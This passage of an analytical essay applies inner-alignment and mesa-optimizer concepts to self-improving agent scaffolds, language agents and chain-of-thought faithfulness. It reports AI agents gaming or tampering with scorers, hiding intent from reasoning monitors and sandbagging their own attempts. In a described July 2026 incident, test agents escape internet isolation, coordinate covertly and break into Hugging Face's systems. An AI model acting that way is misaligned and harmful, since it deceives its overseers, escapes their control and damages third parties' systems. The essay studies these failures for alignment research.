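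In each round, the agent attempts every task at least twice. A second agent reads the records of these attempts and reports on why they failed or succeeded. A third agent then edits the harness and lists, for each edit, the tasks it expects to fix and those it might break. The next round tests these predictions, and the program reverses edits that did not work. The editing agent cannot change the scoring code, switch to another model or give the model a larger reasoning budget, so it can raise the score only by changing the harness.

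All three agents used GPT-5.4. Over ten rounds, which took about 32 hours, the score on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 69.7% to 77.0%. OpenAI's Codex harness scored 71.9%. The gain is six or seven tasks, measured on the same tasks that guided the search. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which the search had not used, the new harness solved 75.6% and the starting one 75.2%, a difference of two tasks, though the new harness used 12% fewer tokens.

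Lin and colleagues also added each type of change to the starting harness separately:

| Component | What the search wrote | Score with this change alone |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | 12 lessons about unusual cases | 75.3% |
| Tools | A 1,364-line command tool that shows hints from nearby files | 73.0% |
| Middleware | A required final check that imitates the benchmark's own check | 71.9% |
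| System prompt | 79 lines of general working rules | 67.4% |

The separate gains from the first three changes add up to 11.1 points. Combined with the new prompt, they gained only 7.3 points, partly because several of the changes made the agent check its work repeatedly. On the hardest tasks, the harness with only the new memory scored 63.3%, while the complete harness scored 53.3%.

The harness's final check imitates the benchmark's objective, but it examines one finished answer rather than ranking several, so it resembles Demski's filter more than a search for the best option.

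### A mesa-optimizer made of code

The outer search of the Darwin Gödel Machine is a base optimizer. It searches through possible agents, and its base objective is the benchmark score, which affects each agent's chance of becoming a parent and determines which agent counts as the best. It doesn't use gradients, but Hubinger and colleagues count genetic algorithms, like gradient descent, as local searches that can be base optimizers.

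Most parts of the scaffold this search produces are not optimizers. A tool that replaces a passage in a file, for example, doesn't compare options. But the step that writes three patches and keeps the one with the highest regression test score is an optimizer, because it searches through options for one that does well on an objective in its code. The outer search kept this step because agents that had it solved more tasks. The agent therefore fits the definition of a mesa-optimizer, with the regression test score as its mesa-objective, although none of the model's weights have changed.

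People may have written part of this mesa-objective, because the functions that calculate the test score and break ties seem to have been in the starting agent's code already, and the search only made the agent use them to choose its patches. In the Polyglot agent, the search added both the measure and the step that uses it to choose.

Suppose a search adds the step "write three answers and keep the one that passes the most visible tests", while the benchmark scores each answer with hidden tests. On one task, the agent writes these patches:

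| Patch | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects the error, but one outdated visible test expects the old behavior | 4 of 5 | Passes all |
| Gives the right output only for the visible tests | 5 of 5 | Fails |
| Does not correct the error | 3 of 5 | Fails |

The agent keeps the second patch, although only the first would earn credit on the benchmark. Passing visible tests is a proxy for solving the task, and the search has made it the agent's objective. The search will keep this step if it helps more often than it hurts. Suppose the agent solves 40 of 100 benchmark tasks without the step. If adding the step lets it solve 20 more but makes it fail 5 of the original 40, the score rises to 55.

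A company might then use the agent on projects with few tests, many of them outdated. If the agent would again solve 40 of 100 tasks without the step, but the step now corrects only 3 wrong answers and replaces 10 correct ones with wrong ones, it solves 33. It is still good at finding answers that pass visible tests, just as the maze agent is still good at finding red objects. The agent is pseudo-aligned, and its mesa-objective, passing visible tests, is written in a line of code.

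The same problem could affect the real SWE-bench agent. A patch that leaves an error in place but breaks nothing else can do as well on regression tests as one that corrects it. The choice between them then depends on the language model that breaks ties. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the agent discards a correct patch.

The researchers do report a failure of outer alignment, in which the base objective itself was at fault. Claude sometimes claimed to have used a tool when it had not, and the researchers had the Darwin Gödel Machine search for a way to prevent this. One agent soon got a perfect score without solving the problem, by interfering with how the researchers measured it. Another made some real progress and scored 1.67 out of 2. The researchers had hidden the scoring functions from the agents during self-editing, and found that such cheating was more common without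 this precaution.

### How far the parallel with gradient descent holds

One objection to the parallel is that people can read the code the search finds. A reviewer can see that the agent ranks patches by their test scores and can change the criterion, which is much harder with an objective in weights. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by one of the institutions behind the project, says the researchers detected the false perfect score because they could trace every change. The objection considerably weakens the parallel for detection and repair. The mismatch still arises the same way, because the outer search selects for the benchmark score whether or not anyone reads the code. Larger scaffolds also take more effort to read, and when a language model breaks ties between patches, part of the criterion is in the model's weights.

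These searches also take very few steps. A run of the Darwin Gödel Machine produces 81 agents, including the first, and picking one of them amounts to about 6.3 bits of selection by the measure that Hubinger and colleagues use. That is too little to build a search procedure out of random code or to fit a proxy closely to the benchmark, so the proxies that end up in a scaffold are likely to be simple ones that a programmer would recognize.

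But a short search also does less to remove bad proxies. If an agent's true success rate is 40%, its score on 60 tasks has a standard error of about 6 points. A step that lowers the true rate by 3 points could easily look like an improvement. The small number of steps therefore reduces the chance of a finely tuned mesa-objective, but not of a crude and harmful one.

The most important difference is that a language model proposes the edits. Gradient descent uses the gradient to find small changes that would reduce the loss, but it doesn't draw on any knowledge of software. A language model was trained on many programs that generate several answers and keep the best, and it can write the whole procedure in one edit. Hubinger and colleagues expected local search to have trouble finding optimizers if much of the procedure had to be in place before it improved performance. In the Darwin Gödel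 Machine, a single edit turned a loop that retried failed patches into one that compared three good patches. In this respect, a search over scaffolds may find mesa-optimizers more easily than gradient descent does.

The language model also changes where the mesa-objective comes from. The model proposes a criterion learned in training, and the benchmark only affects whether that criterion survives. If the model had its own objective, it might write that objective into the scaffold, which would be closer to an intelligent agent creating a subagent than to ordinary training. Neither research group reports such a case.

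In Agentic Harness Engineering, a model predicted the effects of its own edits, which gives some idea of how well it understood them. Of the tasks it expected to fix, 33.7% improved, compared with 6.5% for random predictions. It was much worse at anticipating harm. Only 11.8% of the tasks it thought might get worse did, compared with 5.6% for random predictions, and it foresaw only 11.1% of the tasks that got worse. A model may therefore add a selection step for a good reason and still not anticipate where the step's criterion will fail. The benchmark has to reveal those failures, as in gradient descent, and it can reveal only the ones that occur on its own tasks.

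The Darwin Gödel Machine also differs from gradient descent because its agents carry out part of the search that produces them. An agent appears to run the same function when it solves a task and when it edits itself, so an agent that ranks patches by test scores would also rank possible changes to its own code that way. Its mesa-objective could then influence which changes the base optimizer gets to test, whereas a network in ordinary training does not choose among its own updates. An agent with a bad criterion can affect only the changes it proposes, because fixed code scores the results. Later systems also change the outer search. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), guides its search with a measure that covers an agent's descendants, and Hyperagents, described in *SIA*, lets the search edit its own rules for modifying agents.

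## Whether inner alignment covers optimization outside the weights

A line of code that ranks patches by their test scores can fit the definition of a mesa-optimizer, but it may not raise the problem that worried Hubinger and colleagues, which was objectives that nobody chose or can read. In orchestrators and scaffolds, people often wrote the goal, and anyone with access can read it. Researchers disagree about how much of the inner alignment problem remains in such systems.

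### When people wrote the goal and the loop

On the simplest view, inner alignment does not apply when people wrote both the goal and the loop that pursues it, because every failure is then a failure of specification. For example, AlphaEvolve's evaluator tested tiling programs only on perfect squares. The only objective was the one in the evaluator's code, and engineers could correct the fault without looking inside a neural network.

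Some alignment researchers extend this argument to trained networks. They argue that an objective has no definite meaning apart from its data. For example, an engineer could make a classifier trained on labeled photographs call every cat a dog by swapping the "cat" and "dog" labels either in the loss function or in the data, with exactly the same result. If the first change is an error in the objective, the second seems to be the same kind of error. By the same reasoning, a set of training mazes in which every door is red is a bad specification, because it does not distinguish doors from red things. On this view, if designers completely specified what they want through the objective and data together, the best-scoring network would be safe. The only remaining inner alignment problem would be that a real search might settle on a different network, one that exploits weaknesses in the search.

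Defenders of the distinction reply that a problem can be inner and outer at once. They also point out that training never has the complete information this argument assumes. Training scores a network on only a sample of situations, so something other than the score determines what the network does in the rest. Engineers already rely on this when they stop training early, accepting a worse score on their stated objective because the network often does better on new data. On this account, inner alignment concerns whatever determines the behavior that the objective and the data leave open. Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* argues that the core of the problem is a missing safety argument, since nobody knows how to rule out that training has produced a misaligned mesa-optimizer.

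The simple view is therefore convincing for a scaffold that runs a search with its whole objective in code, but much less so for an orchestrator, where a trained component fills gaps in the goal. A program that counts tiles can score any arrangement without help. A request for five nut-free dinners under £60 leaves much more open, such as whether the same soup five times would be acceptable, and a language model has to decide.

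### The model that sets the subgoals

Even a perfect search needs something to tell it what to search for. A*, a standard algorithm for finding the cheapest path to a destination, shows why this matters. For each partial path, ending at a point n, it computes

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n),$$

where g is the cost so far and h is an estimate of the remaining cost, called a heuristic. It then extends the path with the lowest total. If one path has covered 4 km and has an estimated 5 km left, and another has covered 3 km and has an estimated 8 km left, A* extends the one with a total of 9 km before the one with a total of 11 km.

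In an online discussion, alignment researchers debated a proposal to find the search process inside a trained network and point it at a goal that people choose. One participant contrasted two designs. In the first, the whole system is an A* search algorithm. Its weights contain a set of possible world states, a set of actions, a way to predict what each action does, and a goal function. The system searches for a plan, takes the first step and repeats. The goal function is its mesa-objective, and replacing that function would redirect the whole system.

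In the other design, the system calls A* as a subroutine. Another part of the system formulates a useful subgoal, translates it into a problem A* can solve, and acts on the answer. The participant thought the main alignment work would be on the part that formulates the subgoals. They also doubted that this system was a mesa-optimizer, because they could not see what its mesa-objective would be.

An orchestrator with tools resembles the system that calls A*. To plan the dinners, it might call a hand-written program that finds the five cheapest meals satisfying a list of conditions. If the orchestrator passes on only "no nuts" and "under £60", the program may return lentil soup for every night. A better search would not help, because the fault is in the conditions the orchestrator wrote. The program's objective is readable, but a reviewer who checked only the program would find nothing wrong.

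The proposal's defender replied that choosing subgoals can itself be part of a search. A planner can divide a problem into smaller ones and call itself on each, so developers would need to control only the goal of the outermost call. People seem able to work this way. Someone asked to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice can work out the steps without having done it before. The skeptic accepted that a trained network might have this structure, but expected most networks to depend more on heuristics tuned to their training than on search.

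Part of the disagreement is about how much search contributes compared with whatever proposes the options. No computer can examine 10¹⁰⁰ plans. A model might compare ten or even a million, so the result depends heavily on which ones it proposes. Suppose the quality of its plans follows a normal distribution. The best of 100 plans is on average about 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical one. If the model's estimates of quality correlate at only 0.4 with true quality, picking the plan with the highest estimate still gains about 1 standard deviation. Even a crude comparison is worthwhile, but it cannot pick a plan that the model never proposed. A developer who replaced the criterion for choosing among plans would still depend on which plans the model tends to propose.

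The view that the problem stays in the model seems right about where the difficulty is, but it does not show that the difficulty is always one of inner alignment. Two orchestrators could send the program the same conditions, both omitting variety in meals, for different reasons. One omits it through an ordinary mistake. The other omits it because graders approve repetitive menus faster, and so would be applying a criterion that the user never gave it.

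### Goals in readable text

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are much more optimistic about systems in which a language model interprets a written goal. In 2023 they argued that *language agents*, whose scaffolds store goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences, are easier to align than agents trained by reward. They claim these agents reduce three problems.

One problem is reward misspecification, which corresponds to outer misalignment. Researchers tried to teach an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one by rewarding it for the height of the red brick's underside, and the agent learned to turn the brick over. With a language agent, a developer could write "put the red brick on the blue one", and the model would distinguish stacking a brick from turning it over. Another problem is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns the wrong goal from a correct reward.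 Agents trained to open chests where keys were scarce kept collecting keys they didn't need when keys were plentiful. A language agent can infer from text about keys opening chests that spare keys are useless. The remaining problem is that neural networks are hard to interpret, whereas a person can read a language agent's goals and plans in its files.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also estimated how much this could reduce the risk that humanity loses control of artificial general intelligence. They started from four conditional probabilities by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and lowered three of them, once by a lot and once by less:

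| Condition for a catastrophe | Carlsmith's estimate | With a large reduction | With a modest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Some systems meet inputs that lead them to seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| They gain enough power to disempower humanity permanently | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
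| **All four together** | **about 10%** | **about 0.05%** | **about 1.9%** |

The reductions are illustrative, but all three hold only if the readable text governs what the agent does. If there is a one-in-five chance that it doesn't, and Carlsmith's estimates apply unchanged in that case, the large reduction gives an overall risk of 0.2 × 9.9% + 0.8 × 0.05%, or about 2%, which is 40 times the figure in the table. Most of that risk comes from the case where the text doesn't govern the agent's behavior.

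*Aligned AI via monitoring objectives in AutoGPT-like systems* gives a reason to think that it would be. The post assumes that a single call to a language model cannot pursue an objective successfully. A system that acts in the world has to respond to feedback over many calls, so it must pass information about its objective from one call to the next, where an overseer can read it. This oversight fails if the information takes another route or if the system disguises it. Disguise could arise without deception, because training the whole system for performance could favor compressed messages that people cannot read. Deliberate deception would be harder, because the model would have to write a prompt that produces the same hidden objective in the next call without alerting the overseer. Seth Herd, who has written about the alignment of similar systems, agreed in a comment that the approach could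 go wrong but has a lot of promise. He thinks the alternatives have the same drawbacks and additional ones.

Critics have raised the less obvious concern that a model may interpret a sentence differently than a human reader does, even without deliberate concealment. Some older GPT-3 models reacted bizarrely to certain strings of text, and training data may contain harmful associations that an innocent-looking prompt could trigger. One critic spent a few hours looking for such prompts in a simple scaffold and found none that a casual observer would miss. Ordinary ambiguity may be a more common problem. A user reported that AutoGPT, an early agent scaffold, tried to contact the UK tax authority after he had asked it only to find people advertising tax avoidance schemes. The goal was readable, but he had not specified where the agent should stop.

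A goal in a text file is also easier for the agent to change. An agent with access to its own prompts could edit a sentence, whereas to alter a goal in its weights it would first have to work out how the weights represent that goal. People still keep the advantage, but they have to restrict access to the file and keep a record of edits.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought that if the underlying model had goals of its own, it would find them hard to pursue, because nobody tells it that its answers drive an agent, its weights do not change while the agent operates, and any long-term plan would have to be in the agent's readable memory. This reasoning fits the scaffolds of 2023 better than later ones. Anthropic's lead agent receives a prompt that explains how to direct subagents, and Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5's weights on the results of delegation. A model also doesn't need to store a plan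 to act consistently. If its weights make it prefer reports that merely look complete, that preference will affect every call.

### Failures without an explicit search

A consistent preference of this kind might involve no search, and some researchers think the concept of a mesa-optimizer is too narrow because it excludes such cases. The agent that collects too many keys could be one of them. A small network that passes its input through a few layers can learn to head for the nearest key without comparing plans, and in a room full of keys it behaves much like an agent that tries to maximize keys. People might also fail the strict definition, since the brain presumably has no part that encodes one explicit objective for the rest to maximize.

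One proposal is to replace "mesa-optimizer" with "malign generalization", which covers any system whose abilities carry over to new situations while its objective does not. Another commenter preferred an intermediate category for systems that act goal-directed enough that it is useful to attribute a goal to them, when that goal differs from the base objective. The commenter worried that readers of the 2019 paper prepare only for the most specific case, a network with an explicit search, world model and utility function, and that a safety method designed for this case might fail on the others.

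Demski made a similar point in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*. He uses "mesa-controller" for a learned system that steers effectively toward an objective, whether it searches or uses simpler strategies, and argues that equally effective systems are equally concerning. One reason to worry less about those that do not search is that it is unclear why training would give a network a stock of effective strategies for an objective it never rewarded. Demski replied that this would make them easier to guard against but would not justify leaving them out.

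The narrow definition is still useful because it separates systems that need different repairs. Developers can redirect a search with a separate objective by changing the objective, but they can change a collection of habits only by retraining. The two kinds of system are also likely to behave differently in unfamiliar situations. For instance, an orchestrator that pursues parallel work as a goal is more likely to look for workarounds than one that delegates out of habit. Researchers who drop the requirement of search need another way to exclude the bottle cap, and attributing goals based on behavior brings back the difficulty that Filan described. It is probably better to use the narrow term for the mechanism and not treat the mechanism's absence as evidence of safety.

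### Where the positions divide

Much of the disagreement arises because the word "learned" is ambiguous. The 2019 definition does not require a learned objective to be in weights, so it covers the patch-ranking rule in the Darwin Gödel Machine but not a prompt written by an engineer. Text that a model writes during a task and then follows, such as GPT-6.1 Sol's reminders to itself not to use subagents, fits neither case. No person wrote the reminders and no outer search selected them, but they affected what the system did. They also did not exist before release, so nobody could have reviewed them then.

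The requirement that an optimizer search explicitly matters most for predicting how a system will generalize or for repairing it, and less for simply judging whether it could do harm.

A third dispute is over whether the written goal governs the system's behavior, and evidence can address this one most directly. If it does, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are largely right, and most orchestrator failures will come from badly specified goals. If it doesn't, people can read and approve the goal and still not know what the system will pursue.

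### Whether written reasoning can be trusted

Researchers have mostly studied this through *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines faithful reasoning by the path that information takes from the prompt P through the written reasoning C to the answer A:

$$P \rightarrow C \rightarrow A$$

Reasoning is unfaithful if the model can also go directly from P to A. For reasoning to be faithful, C must contain everything needed to reach the answer, and the model must use it.

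In a common experiment, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a suggestion that a particular answer is correct. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that when reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning rely on a hint, they mention it less than 20% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews research that found unfaithful reasoning in natural settings too, and describes faithfulness as varying with the model and the task.

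Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had discounted an earlier experiment of this type for two reasons. They expected that language agents would not receive biased prompts, and GPT-4 did not show the effect when they tried to reproduce it. The later results undermine the second reason. The first is also doubtful for an orchestrator, because it reads web pages and subagents' reports that may contain misleading suggestions.

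Evidence from inside models supports the same conclusion. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that Anthropic researchers traced the computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found cases where the model made up plausible steps to support an answer it had been given. It also describes an experiment in which a second model monitored an agent's reasoning for reward hacking. When training pressure was too strong, the agent learned to hide its intent and kept cheating. *Aligned AI via monitoring objectives in AutoGPT-like systems* warned about this kind of disguise.

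However, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform the task. The questions with hints are a poor guide to such tasks, because a model can copy a suggested answer without reasoning. But the paper also cites a finding that models can go on writing long after they have settled on an answer. A long chain of thought doesn't prove that the model needed it.

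An orchestrator's plan probably falls on the more reliable side, because its subagents can act only on written instructions. If the plan assigns 70 companies to seven subagents, the work is actually divided that way, but the orchestrator's stated reason for the division may not be the actual one. It might divide every list into groups of ten and add an explanation afterwards. Reading the plan would then show what the system was about to do, but not what would make it act differently.

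Developers can also test the reason an orchestrator gives for delegating. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, describes a method that changes the factors presented as decisive in a model's reasoning and checks whether its behavior changes accordingly. This resembles the test of telling an orchestrator about a database that lists every director, except that the investigator would change whatever the orchestrator gave as its reason. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini predicted that models would pass this kind of test. They expected the pros and cons that GPT-4 lists for a plan to match the changes it would make to the plan in other circumstances. The research on hints gives some reason to doubt this, but it mostly concerns single answers, not plans for dividing a task.

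### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI called these actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The fullest account of the agents' behavior is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

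OpenAI had intended to keep the agents completely separate from one another, according to Redwood Research. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Nobody had assigned an orchestrator, but one agent took on much of that role. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports that this agent issued about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and that the agents that received them often delegated further. In a sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it.

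The agents' written reasoning gives some idea of their aims. In a summary published under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked, in order to trick it or tamper with it. Many agents had decided that their tasks were impossible, and the investigators estimated that 30–40% of the benchmark's targets could not be exploited in the intended way. The agents had a general way to cheat within four hours, but they wrongly expected the scorer to reject answers that clearly came from cheating, so they spent days trying to get those answers accepted.

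This resembles the maze in which the doors are no longer red. Solving a task and satisfying its scorer usually go together, but here agents could satisfy the scorer without solving the task, and many competently pursued a high score. Their behavior is strong evidence that agents do not always pursue the written task, particularly when it may be impossible.

A simple wish for a high score does not explain everything the agents did, though. Some deliberately ended their own attempts so that the others would gain information. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes one that wrote "We should obey collective", tried to delay, and then apparently agreed to an experiment that would make it fail its task. Such agents may have had little to lose, because the others tended to recruit those that had nearly exhausted their budgets or already expected disqualification. They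 may also have been imitating the cooperative tone of the messages they read.

The shared goal was therefore in text, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would expect, but no person had written that text. The goal developed on the message board and in the agents' reasoning, and other agents adopted it when they read the board. Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, which made their plans easier to reconstruct. That helps only if someone reads the plans in time, and according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, the agents had been getting into other systems for two months before anyone realized what they were doing.

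Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had suggested that less capable AI systems could monitor agents' plans automatically. The investigation shows how this can go wrong. The investigators had far too many records to read by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the AI analysis "very credulous" because the agents' own justifications often swayed it. When one agent submitted malicious code under a misleading description, the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis suggested that the first might have been too harsh, since other agents had approved the submission. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but Mother Jones reports that they were not confident they would have noticed.

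None of this establishes what was in the weights. One internal OpenAI model accounted for most of the activity and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%, yet the agents did not all behave alike. One called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another helped start the attack but later rejected a plan to manipulate people. These differences suggest that what each agent had read and done mattered a lot. The weights could still contain a tendency to seek a scorer's approval, since that tendency could lead to different actions in different circumstances.

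Whether such a tendency would be an inner or an outer alignment failure depends on the model's training. Agents had already begun leaving one another notes during training runs in May. If attempts that used those notes to cheat earned higher rewards, gradient descent reinforced the cheating, and the failure was an outer one, caused by what OpenAI rewarded. If training rewarded only honest solutions and the model still learned to pursue the scorer's approval, the failure would be much closer to inner misalignment. METR's investigation did not cover the incidents during training. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine what "motives" drive such behavior and how training and deployment produce them.

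Investigators could help separate these explanations by giving the same model the same impossible tasks without a message board, and promising full credit for reporting that a task was impossible. If the model reported this and stopped, its earlier behavior probably depended on the benchmark's rules and the influence of other agents. If it still tried to manipulate the scorer, with nothing to gain under the written rules, the case for an objective in its weights would be much stronger. However, the investigators had no access to the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and restricted its own researchers' access.
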